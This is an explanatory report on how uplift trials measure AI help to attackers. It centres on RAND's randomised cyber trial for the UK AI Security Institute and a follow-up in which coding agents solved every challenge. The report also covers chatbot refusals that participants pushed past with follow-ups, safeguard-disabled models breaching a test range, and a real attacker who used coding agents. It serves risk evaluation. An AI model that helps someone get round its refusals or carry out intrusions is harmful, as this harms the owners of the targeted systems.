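# Human-in-the-loop uplift trials for AI cyber capability: how they are designed and what their results can support

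## What an uplift trial is and how it is built

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The method comes from medicine. Researchers divide comparable people into groups, called arms, and set everyone the same task. They give one arm the AI system, withhold it from the control arm, and compare the results. In cybersecurity, the task is usually to attack a computer system that the researchers built for the trial and isolated from real networks. Uplift is the change in a person's success, speed or cost on the task due to AI access, measured against a stated baseline.

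Interest in measuring uplift comes largely from AI developers' own safety rules. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) compares the rules of the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These rules typically call for stronger safeguards once a model could help people with little security expertise mount sophisticated attacks, or could carry out a whole attack by itself. The first condition depends partly on the people using the model, so nobody can check it by testing the model alone.

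A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of problems that a model works through by itself, cannot measure uplift on its own for two reasons. First, it doesn't involve a person. Someone using the model may ask the wrong question, miss a wrong answer or give up before getting a useful one, but may also rescue a model that would have got stuck. Second, a benchmark score has no unaided baseline. If a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles and novices with a search engine also solve 60%, access to the model may add very little. This gap motivated *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues. Language models were scoring increasingly well on biology benchmarks, but it was still unclear whether novices did better with them than with the internet alone.

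Uplift can also be zero or negative, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues call the term a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), for which they interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the AI. Each participant has two possible results, one with the model and one without, but researchers see only one of them. Assigning the model at random roughly balances talent and motivation across the groups, so researchers can use the control group's results to estimate how the AI group would have done without it.

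### The parts of a trial

Researchers designing an uplift trial start by choosing a threat actor, the kind of attacker whose prospects they want to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to write down the skills, tools and resources they assume this attacker has, anywhere from a novice to a well-resourced professional group. Most of its members' thresholds concern novices and generally don't cover how highly skilled attackers might use AI tools, although the Forum notes that such attackers may be able to do the most harm. A trial that follows these thresholds will therefore recruit novices, and its result will not apply to a skilled team.

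Actual attackers do not volunteer for studies, so students, professionals and hobbyists stand in for them. Paskov and colleagues point out that these participants' motives and incentives differ from an attacker's. The less the participants resemble attackers, the less reliable the estimate is. Researchers can at least specify the participants' skill level. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set both a minimum and a maximum for a trial on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. To count as a non-expert in chemistry, a person needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. A cyber trial can group people in the same way by programming or security experience, and can randomise separately within each skill tier so that neither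 arm ends up with most of the strong participants.

Researchers need to account for participants' skill with AI as carefully as their skill with computers. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed six months later. Researchers can give everyone a short training session, or test participants' proficiency and balance the arms on it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that a representative sample is probably impossible for this kind of study, and recommends recording each participant's background as fully as the ethics rules allow.

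The target sits in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the test from reaching real systems. The simplest kind of target is a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF). Ghanem (2025) explained the set-up in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the testing work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The player connects to a deliberately vulnerable server on which the organisers have hidden a string of text, the flag, and scores by finding and submitting it. A computer can grade the answer by comparing two strings. Players post solutions to public CTFs online, so those solutions may be in a model's training data. AISI therefore commissioned its own challenges, but these lacked the free human baseline that a public competition supplies, so AISI had to get people to attempt them.

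A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The attacker has to explore it, back out of dead ends and use information from one machine on another. Success can mean achieving an effect, such as getting data out of the network, rather than finding a string. Ranges resemble a company's systems more closely than CTFs do, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that they can still fall short of real conditions because they may have no defenders.

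Many trials and tests arrange their tasks as an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the attack to reach its goal. The chance of finishing depends heavily on the hardest step, so help with an easier step may barely change it. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 10% chance at a fifth, and that the steps are independent. The chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 6.6%. An AI system that makes one of the easy steps certain increases the chance of finishing to about 7.3%, while one that raises the hard step from 10% to 30% increases it to about 20%. A chain is also only one route to the goal. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on the route a study specifies does not rule out uplift on other routes.

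A trial also needs to specify what "AI access" means. It may mean a chat window or an agent, which is a model that runs commands itself through a harness (the software that gives it tools and memory). Safety filters also matter, as does the amount of elicitation, which is the effort put into prompts, tools and budget to draw out what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates tests made before a developer adds safeguards, which look for the upper limit of a model's ability, from tests made afterwards. Participants who use a public product are subject to its refusals, so the uplift they show already reflects any help the model withheld.

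The product may change during the trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one person who saw a nominally unchanged model refuse more requests after an update and could no longer access the earlier version. If early and late participants use different versions, the trial's result is an average over two treatments. Using a fixed version throughout avoids this, but only the provider can supply one.

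The control group's tools determine what "without AI" means, and they have become hard to define. Search engines now build AI answers into their results, and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home, whereas a placebo patient in a drug trial cannot easily buy the experimental drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for model evaluations, lists both problems. If AI helps at the task, either problem makes the measured uplift too small. Researchers respond with restricted laptops, blocked sites, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. But if the restrictions also remove ordinary search engines, the control group is worse equipped than any real attacker, and the measured uplift is too large. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the people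 who work alone should keep their usual web search and documentation.

The time limit can determine whether a model's help shows up as a higher success rate or only as faster completion. Suppose a model makes everyone twice as fast but teaches them nothing they could not work out themselves. Under a two-hour limit, it will raise the success rate because more people will finish in time. Under a two-week limit, both arms may finish, and only their completion times will differ. Published limits vary widely. RAND, a nonprofit research institution, gave participants in its cyber trial for UK AISI up to eight hours, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

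The endpoint is the result used to judge the trial. Capturing a flag is an unambiguous endpoint, but a participant who got nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one who never started, so researchers often add intermediate checkpoints. They should fix the endpoint before they see the data, since a trial with many possible endpoints will usually have one that looks impressive by luck. The biology team publicly registered its trial before participants began work, and registered its statistical plan before anyone doing the analysis knew who had been in which arm. Gupta and colleagues say the plan should also include the decision rule, which is the size of effect that would count as material.

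The last part of the design is logging. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recorded every prompt and model response during a 24-hour university hacking competition, and surveyed participants before and after. Such records show whether people in the AI arm used the model, at which step it helped, and whether they did more than paste its output. Logs cannot correct for the fact that participants know whether they have the AI, and those who expect it to help may try harder. Automatic grading keeps that expectation from affecting the scoring, but not from affecting participants' effort.

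### How much the person contributes

The supervision level describes how much the person does, from doing the work with AI advice to only setting a goal and checking the outcome. This division of labour can differ greatly between trials that both report results for "people with AI".

| Supervision level | What the person does | What success mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Does the work and asks the model questions along the way | The person's ability to ask well, judge the answers and act on them |
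| Step-by-step direction | Chooses each next action and has an agent carry it out | The person's plan and the agent's execution |
| Occasional hints | Lets the agent run and steps in when it is stuck | The agent's plan, plus whatever knowledge the hints contain |
| Goal and check | States the goal, then verifies the result | The agent and its harness |

Ghanem described how AISI staff gave hints to an agent during a challenge. An agent normally runs in a loop in which the model picks an action, and the software executes it, returns the output and sends a standard prompt to continue with whatever step seems best. AISI staff could step in between actions and suggest that the agent try something different. They did this to see how close the agent was to solving the challenge, and Ghanem called the outcome qualitative. If an agent succeeds after three good hints from an expert, a skilled operator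 could probably repeat that success, but a novice might not know what to suggest.

RAND's later test of agents nearly fits the bottom row. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave an agent simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to work around hung processes.

In studies further down the table, the participant's skill matters less and the result is closer to what the model achieves alone. To show this, Vaccaro and colleagues would require three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Without the AI-alone condition, a reader cannot tell whether the person added anything or only relayed the model's answer.

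### Calculating uplift

Write *p*₁ for the share of people who succeed with AI and *p*₀ for the share who succeed without it. Write *t*₁ and *t*₀ for the typical completion times in the two groups. Three measures are in common use:

- Difference in success rates: *D* = *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points
- Ratio of success rates: *U* = *p*₁ / *p*₀
- Ratio of completion times: *S* = *t*₀ / *t*₁, where 2 means twice as fast

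Cost per success needs its own accounting, because wages and model fees both enter into it.

Suppose 40 people attempt a challenge with AI and 20 succeed, while another 40 attempt it without AI and 12 succeed. The success rates are 50% and 30%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points and the ratio of the rates is about 1.67. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5/40 + 0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 0.107. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 21 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 41 points. Even with 80 people and an apparently large effect, the result is consistent with an AI system that has no effect and with one that more than doubles the success rate.

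Suppose a quarter of the control group secretly used AI and gained as much from it as the AI arm did. That quarter would have a success rate of 50% instead of 30%, which would raise the control group's overall rate to 35% and shrink the expected uplift from 20 points to 15.

The difference and the ratio can rank the same results in opposite orders. A rise from 1% to 3% is a ratio of 3 but a difference of only 2 points, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a ratio of 1.5 but a difference of 20 points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks with different scoring. But the ratio is unstable when the success rate without AI is near zero, and it is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues interpret an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked altogether. That interpretation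 is risky in a small trial, because zero successes among 40 participants is compatible with a true success rate of a few per cent, and one lucky success in the control group would make the ratio finite. Reporting both success rates alongside any ratio avoids most of these problems.

Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which divides the joint result by the better of the two solo results, the person's or the AI's. If the AI in the invented example had solved the challenge in 55% of solo runs, the synergy ratio would be 50/55, or about 0.91. The AI would still have raised people's success rate by 20 points, but together they would have scored 5 points lower than the AI alone.

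Comparing completion times can mislead because only participants who finish have one. In the invented trial, the comparison is between 20 finishers with AI and 12 without. If AI helped eight weaker participants finish, they probably finished late and raised the average time for their arm. The speed ratio could then be close to 1 even if AI saved everyone time. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of this kind from RAND's cyber trial: novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

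Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, deals with part of the problem by keeping people who ran out of time in the data as "not finished by the limit". *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an early cyber uplift study by Meta, used it to compare how quickly volunteers completed the phases of an attack with and without a language model. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without. When the same person reached equivalent phases both times, they were on average 9 minutes 12 seconds faster per phase with the model. The difference in completions over time was not statistically significant for novices (p = 0.34) or experts (p = 0.75).

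Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because every volunteer attempted one challenge without the model and then a different one with it. Practice, fatigue and any difference in difficulty between the two challenges could also have affected the comparison, and the researchers said they could not attribute the gain to the model. Gupta and colleagues also had one group work first without a model and then with it, but they added a group that had the model from the start and another that never had it. This design can measure how much the model helps people make a plan from scratch, by comparing the separate groups, and how much it helps them revise a plan, by comparing the same people's work before and after they get the model.

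### Trials and expert-supervised tests

In an expert-supervised test, an AI system attacks a target while experts watch and check the result, and there is no comparison group. Such a test can provide *p*₁, or often just a single success, but not *p*₀. Much of what developers call red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, also lacks a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely record what a motivated person could have done with conventional tools. Gupta and colleagues accept that red-teaming can prove a model is able to do something at least once, but they do not consider it a stable basis for judging how much the model helps a population of non-experts.

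An uplift trial measures the performance of a person using an AI system, whereas in a supervised test of the system itself, the person is there to keep it safe, guide it or confirm that the attack worked. People often confuse the two because both involve a person, an AI system and a sandboxed target, and "human in the loop" describes either. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of a model's maximum ability are more likely than others to keep humans in the loop, for oversight. The results of these tests also sound the most like uplift.

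Safety frameworks add to the confusion by using the word "uplift" in their thresholds. Google DeepMind has a "Cyber uplift level 1", and Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift". A developer may judge such a threshold from a supervised test and then use the word in its conclusion, although nobody measured a baseline. Sometimes an expert estimates instead that the same job would have taken a person several weeks. That estimate may well be right, but it is a judgement about the baseline and has no uncertainty interval. Thin reporting makes this worse. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' published model descriptions often leave it unclear what an uplift study consisted of, even whether people had a day or a week for the task.

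For some questions, the supervised test is the better trial. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, includes a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in many hardened real-world systems. A control group of novices would add no evidence about that capability. The relevant evidence is how many systems the model broke into, how well defended they were, and whether the supervising experts intervened.

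## RAND's randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute

For attackers with little skill, the most useful evidence is how much better they do with AI than without it. AISI commissioned RAND to measure this in a randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. By the time Aguirre and colleagues published the results in May 2026, industry reports had described the first real cases of criminals misusing AI models, but it was still unclear which attackers gained most, particularly among people less skilled than expert researchers.

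The trial found limited evidence that 2025 chatbots helped participants complete an attack. On the easiest of three attack chains, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it for novices, and 5 points higher for technical participants. Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either arm completed the harder chains.

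### Participants, tasks and tools

RAND gave half of the trial's 157 participants access to AI and assigned the other half to control groups without it. The trial was large for this field. Some of the earlier human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift listed by Gupta and colleagues had only 8 or 10 participants, although one laboratory trial in biology had 153. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab, describes a forerunner. In June 2023, people with differing amounts of hacking experience completed cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources.

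RAND divided its participants into skill tiers, and its main results compare novices with technical participants. According to Sperisen and colleagues, who later ran AI agents on the same challenges, the technical group included some people with a cybersecurity background. The trial did not include expert attackers, so its results do not show how much AI would help a professional intrusion team.

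The three attack chains were capture-the-flag challenges that involved operating on a network, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each chain was a series of questions, so RAND could see how far people got even if they did not finish. Participants had up to eight hours. No defender tried to detect or respond to the attacks, so someone who completed a chain might still fail against a monitored network.

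Participants in the AI arm used the models as chatbots and did the work themselves, which is the "advice" level of supervision. RAND tested several models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline figures pool results across models, so if one model helped a great deal and another barely at all, the pooled uplift would not be accurate for either.

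RAND's online summary describes the controls only as lacking AI access. It does not list the tools they had, or explain how RAND recruited participants and set the boundary between the tiers. The controls' tools matter most for interpreting the result, because if RAND also denied them an ordinary search engine, the 18 points would probably overstate what AI adds.

### Completion of the easiest chain

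The summary gives the difference between the arms but not the completion rate in each. An 18-point uplift could be a rise from 2% to 20%, which would make a rare success ten times as common with AI, or from 50% to 68%, which would mean half of the novices could already complete the attack without help.

The summary also omits the confidence intervals, which could be wide. If each arm had 39 novices, and 20% completed the task without AI and 38% with it, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points. The lack of a statistically significant result therefore does not show that AI is useless to novices.

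Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger estimate for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. The difference could also be due to chance. If there were also 39 technical participants in each arm, and their completion rate rose from 90% to 95%, their uplift would be 13 points lower than the novices', but the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −10 to 36 points. The difference is less certain than either uplift because it combines the error in both.

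A ceiling on the technical group's scores could also produce the pattern. If most technical participants could complete the easiest chain unaided, AI had little room to increase their completion rate. Suppose AI multiplied everyone's odds of completing it by 2.5, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices starting at 20% would rise to about 38%, and technical participants starting at 90% would rise to about 96%. The uplifts would be 18 and 6 points, close to what RAND found, even though AI multiplied the odds equally in both groups. The completion rates in the control arms would show whether this is plausible.

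Other research doesn't settle whether novices or experts should gain more from AI. In the hacking competition studied in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, novices wrote low-quality prompts that led to errors and failed tasks, while experts got better results from richer technical prompts. This would widen the gap between the two groups. But some participants with little or no experience of such challenges used the AI to learn as they went, which could narrow it.

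Picking out a single favourable estimate is also risky. Three chains and two tiers give six completion comparisons. If AI had no effect on any of them and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would reach the usual 5% significance threshold. RAND describes its completion estimates as "generally" insignificant. If one was significant, it would be weak evidence unless RAND had chosen that comparison in advance.

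### Why the harder chains reveal little about uplift

When nearly everyone in both arms fails a task, the difference in completion rates between the arms is close to zero. This is true whether AI was no help or helped people complete several steps before they got stuck.

The failures are still evidence about absolute risk, because people at these skill levels, with a 2025 chatbot and up to eight hours, very rarely completed attacks of this difficulty. The chains were solvable, since the agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested in 2026 completed every challenge in under an hour. The obstacle was therefore something about the 2025 models, the participants, the chat format or the time limit.

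The question-by-question results could show where people got stuck, but fewer people reach each later question in a chain. If half of the remaining participants fail at each question, then of 40 people who start in each arm, 20 reach the second question, 10 the third and only 5 the fourth. One person's success or failure on the fourth question then changes that arm's estimated success rate by 20 percentage points, so researchers can learn almost nothing about how much AI helps with that question.

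Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future measurement concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. A trial could do this by starting some participants partway through a chain, with the earlier questions already solved. All of them would then attempt the difficult step, and random assignment would still make the arms comparable. This would not show whether a novice could have reached that step, so it would make sense to run both versions, with the full chain estimating overall risk and the partial chain estimating how much AI helps at the bottleneck.

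RAND could also have chosen easier chains. More of the control group would have succeeded, which would have made uplift easier to detect, but the chains would have resembled a serious attack less closely. Pilot sessions can help researchers find a level of difficulty at which some participants succeed unaided and others fail.

The biology trial with 153 novices had a similar result, which Gupta and colleagues summarise as no significant uplift on the primary endpoint and a modest benefit at intermediate stages. In both trials, measuring only whether participants finished would have missed a possible effect on how far they got.

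### Onboarding and execution uplift

For novices, uplift was strongest on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They interpret this to mean that AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast onboarding uplift with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance across all the tasks in a chain.

The distinction matters to the threat because onboarding uplift would mostly increase the number of people who start and keep trying, while execution uplift would make those already trying more likely to succeed at each stage, including the difficult later ones.

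A larger uplift at the start is some evidence for onboarding, provided the researchers count everyone who began the chain. The table below uses an invented chain of four questions. Without AI, half of the people who reach each question answer it correctly. In one version AI helps only with the first question, and in the other it helps a little with every question. Each cell gives the share of all starters who have answered that question correctly, with the uplift in percentage points in brackets.

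| Question | Without AI | AI helps only with the first question | AI helps a little with every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% (+20) | 60% (+10) |
| 2 | 25% | 35% (+10) | 36% (+11) |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17.5% (+5) | 21.6% (+9.1) |
| 4 | 6.3% | 8.8% (+2.5) | 13.0% (+6.7) |

If AI helps only at the start, uplift halves with each question because half of the extra people fail each time. If it helps equally throughout, uplift stays fairly level for three questions before it falls. RAND's finding is closer to the first pattern. But AI could help a lot at the start and a little afterwards. RAND could easily have missed the smaller effect because few people reached the later questions.

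Measuring execution only among the people who reach each question can give the wrong answer about whether AI helps. Suppose each arm has 10 strong novices and 30 weak ones. All the strong novices pass the first question with or without AI, but only 6 weak novices pass it without AI, compared with 18 with it. At the second question, AI raises a strong novice's chance of passing from 80% to 90% and a weak novice's from 20% to 30%. Although AI helps both groups, the expected pass rate among those who reach the second question is about 51% with AI and 58% without, because more of the people who reach it in the AI arm are weak novices. Random assignment does not keep the arms comparable once people have dropped out at different rates.

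Even if the early uplift is real, the published results do not separate skill from motivation. A novice who gets through the first question with a chatbot may have learned something useful for the second, or may have learned nothing but feel encouraged to keep working. The chatbot may also have supplied the answer to the first question, which would produce early uplift without adding skill or motivation. Aguirre and colleagues refer to "some combination" of skill and motivation, which leaves the balance between them open.

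Participants also knew whether they had AI, and some of those without it may have felt at a disadvantage and given up sooner. That would increase the measured uplift on the early questions even if nobody learned anything from the chatbots. This part of the effect would be an artefact of the trial, because real attackers without AI would not be comparing themselves with participants who were given it.

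A trial could separate these explanations by adding two arms. In one, participants would lose access to AI after the first question. If they still did better than the control group on later questions, the early help would have had a lasting effect. In the other, participants would be given the first answer, with no explanation and no access to AI. If this group persisted and progressed as well as the group that lost its AI, early success alone would be enough to explain the effect. If it persisted for as long but solved fewer questions, the AI had probably taught the other group something. Records of when people stopped working would help to distinguish persistence from skill.

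Transcripts can also explain a weak result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined participants' conversations with the models in a 2025 laboratory trial in biology. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on experience was not the only barrier. A similar analysis of the cyber trial could check whether a chatbot gave correct advice at the point where each participant got stuck. Wrong advice would indicate a limit of the model, which a newer one might overcome. If the advice was correct and the participant still failed, the participant had trouble understanding it or carrying it out.

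### Completion times

Among participants who completed a challenge, technical participants were 1.4 times faster with AI than without it, and novices were 2.2 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues say the figures may suggest a larger uplift for novices but describe the evidence as limited.

AI access may have changed who finished, and therefore whose times RAND was comparing. This bias can hide a benefit when AI helps slower people finish. It can also create an apparent speed gain even if AI saved no time for anyone who would have finished anyway.

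Suppose that 8 of 40 novices finish without AI and 15 of 40 finish with it, an uplift of about 18 percentage points. Suppose also that 8 of the finishers in the AI arm would have finished without AI, and that they take four hours, the same as the 8 finishers in the other arm. The other seven succeed because the chatbot supplies most of the solution, and they take one hour. The average time among finishers is then 4 hours without AI and 2.6 hours with it. The AI arm looks about 1.5 times faster, although AI did not speed up the novices who could finish unaided.

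With the same numbers of finishers, the ratio can also hide a large gain. Suppose AI cuts the time of the eight regular finishers from four hours to two, and the extra seven only just finish, after seven hours. The average in the AI arm is then about 4.3 hours, so AI appears to slow people down slightly. The true effect on the regular finishers could therefore be much larger or much smaller than the 2.2 that RAND reported for novices. The figure of 1.4 for technical participants is probably less affected by this bias, at least on the easiest chain, because their completion rates differed by only 5 points between arms. But if AI helped some people finish and distracted others who would otherwise have finished, the two groups of finishers could differ by more than those 5 points suggest.

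Researchers can avoid the problem by including everyone and counting anyone who does not finish as having used the full eight hours. The average is then 7.2 hours in the invented control group, about 6.0 in the first AI example and 6.6 in the second, so AI saves time in both examples. This measure keeps the benefit of random assignment because it compares everyone who started. But it combines two effects, finishing more often and finishing faster, so researchers should report it alongside the completion rate.

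### Refusals

Half of the participants with AI access (about 39 of the 78 or 79 people in that arm) had a model refuse to answer a query. Of those, 40% (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups, which Aguirre and colleagues say made participants less efficient. Many refusals apparently slowed people down without stopping them, although these figures don't show how many gave up on a question.

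The trial therefore measured the effect of a safeguarded product. The result is useful for estimating what novices could do with the chatbots publicly available in 2025, but less useful for estimating what the underlying models could contribute if someone bypassed or removed the safeguards. Without refusals, participants would probably have worked at least somewhat faster, and some might have got further.

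*AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on an AISI test in which two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network by themselves. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. RAND did measure help to people, but with safeguards on, so combining the two results would not show how much a model without safeguards helps a person.

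RAND also could not estimate how much refusals hindered participants by comparing those who met refusals with those who did not. Someone stuck on the first question may never ask anything that triggers a refusal, while someone who gets further has to ask about exploiting the target. Participants who met refusals could therefore have better results than the others, even if every refusal slowed them down. A direct estimate would need a third arm that used the same models without refusals. Only the developers could readily supply such models, and they would need to control access tightly.

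Refusals could explain some of the onboarding pattern. Early questions may require only general knowledge of networks and operating systems, which a chatbot will usually provide. If later questions involve plainly offensive requests and the chatbot refuses more of them, uplift will shrink along the chain even if the underlying model could have helped throughout. Counting refusals by question would test this. If refusals were concentrated at the later questions, the safeguards would partly explain the lack of execution uplift, and anyone who could get around them might gain more than RAND's novices did.

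### RAND's recommendations

Two of Aguirre and colleagues' recommendations depend heavily on the onboarding interpretation. The first is that AI developers should avoid enabling new would-be attackers while they continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities. The second is that companies should keep patching known vulnerabilities and prepare for attackers who persist for longer with AI's help. Patching is sensible whatever the trial found. The expectation of greater persistence has weaker support, because the trial did not establish that greater motivation caused novices to progress further.

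The case for better measurement is stronger, because it rests on the trial's difficulties as much as on its estimates. Besides the work on bottleneck tasks, RAND wants researchers to standardise uplift benchmarks for cyber operations and to make studies of people working with AI a routine part of capability assessment. It also proposes a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. This could help show whether the patterns in trials also appear in real attacks, although a correlation would not prove that AI caused an increase in attacks.

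RAND also recommends that regulators require developers to report their models' potential uplift. A rule that required only an "uplift study" would leave developers a lot of freedom, because the phrase doesn't specify the study design, the quantity to be estimated or the direction of the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term for that reason. A developer could report the results of RAND's own trial as an 18-point rise in completion, a 2.2-fold gain in speed or no significant uplift on most measures. To get comparable reports, a regulator would have to specify the participants, the control group's tools, the safeguards and the endpoint, and require success rates for both arms.

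## RAND's follow-up comparing AI agents with the human participants

Participants in RAND's trial used 2025 models as chatbots and had to carry out the attacks themselves. By April 2026, anyone could pay for an agent that runs the commands itself. Sperisen and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the trial, gave such agents the same challenges and published the results in June 2026. The agents solved every challenge. RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could now carry out attacks that both novices and technical participants had failed to complete. But the follow-up had no novice participants, so this conclusion is an inference from what the agents did when researchers ran them.

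### What RAND ran

| | Randomised trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of access | Chatbot | Claude Code, which runs commands itself |
| Who directed the AI | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers, using plain prompts |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agents solved all of them |

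The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. That figure excludes the researchers' time, which would probably have cost more.

RAND's summary doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge, so "solved" could mean that an agent succeeds nearly every time or only occasionally. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of at least one success in five (1 − 0.7⁵). Attackers can also retry, so counting repeated attempts is reasonable when nobody is defending the target, but on a monitored network each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

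The runs were also not fully independent. In at least one case, a model found and built on another model's earlier work on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a security finding, because an agent might exploit a real system faster if the system's owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. It also complicates the measurement, because the second model had an advantage that the human participants presumably lacked. Restoring the target to its original state before each run would remove this problem.

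### Testing the inference

In the trial, participants gained little from 2025 chatbots and almost never finished the harder challenges. Agents available in 2026 finished all of them without expert prompts. RAND infers from this that a person with no security expertise can now finish these challenges by using an agent.

The comparison starts from the premise that people with chatbots rarely finished, which is sound for the harder challenges even if chatbots made some difference. The contrast with AI agents is weaker for the easiest challenge, which more participants could finish.

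The agents' better results are harder to explain, because RAND changed the model, the harness and the amount of human involvement together. The agents may also have done better because the newer model's training data included published solutions to similar problems. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* helps separate the model's effect from the harness's. It tested three Claude models in four harnesses on the 17 new challenges of a university competition. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved, with up to three attempts per challenge.

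| Harness | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

With Sonnet 4.5, switching from the Cybench agent to Claude Code raised the number solved from 3 to 11. Within Claude Code, switching from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 raised it by the same amount. But a better harness did little for Haiku 3.5, the weakest model. The effects of the model and the harness therefore depend on each other, so it would be a mistake to credit each with a fixed share of RAND's improvement.

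Opus 4.1 was also one of the chatbots in RAND's trial. In Claude Code, it solved 8 of the 17 competition challenges. Some of the ability RAND found in 2026 may therefore have already existed in 2025, in a form the trial's participants could not use. RAND could check this by running Claude Code with Opus 4.1 on its own challenges.

The conclusion about people without expertise is plausible but untested. They would first have to get the agent working. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users may find installation daunting, but expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help. A trial could measure the barrier by counting how many novices have a working agent after an hour.

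They would then have to choose a target and a goal for the agent, both of which RAND's challenges supplied. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, testers gave agents a whole domain that hosted several challenges, instead of one challenge at a time. The agents spread their effort across the domain and did not solve every challenge. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, but at $1 to $10 per success the agents were still inexpensive.

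A user also has to recognise when something has gone wrong. RAND's researchers knew that the challenges were solvable and could tell a hung process from a slow one. A novice might wait for hours or give up on an attack that was about to work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while the model made most of those about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction. The study covered ordinary use rather than attacks, and a self-contained challenge needs less planning than most projects, but the results suggest that expertise will matter more when nobody has defined the task in advance.

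Some evidence from real crime supports RAND's findings. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into at least 14 companies by giving coding agents mostly vague instructions. The evidence comes from one recovered set of logs, so we can't tell from it how many similar people tried and failed.

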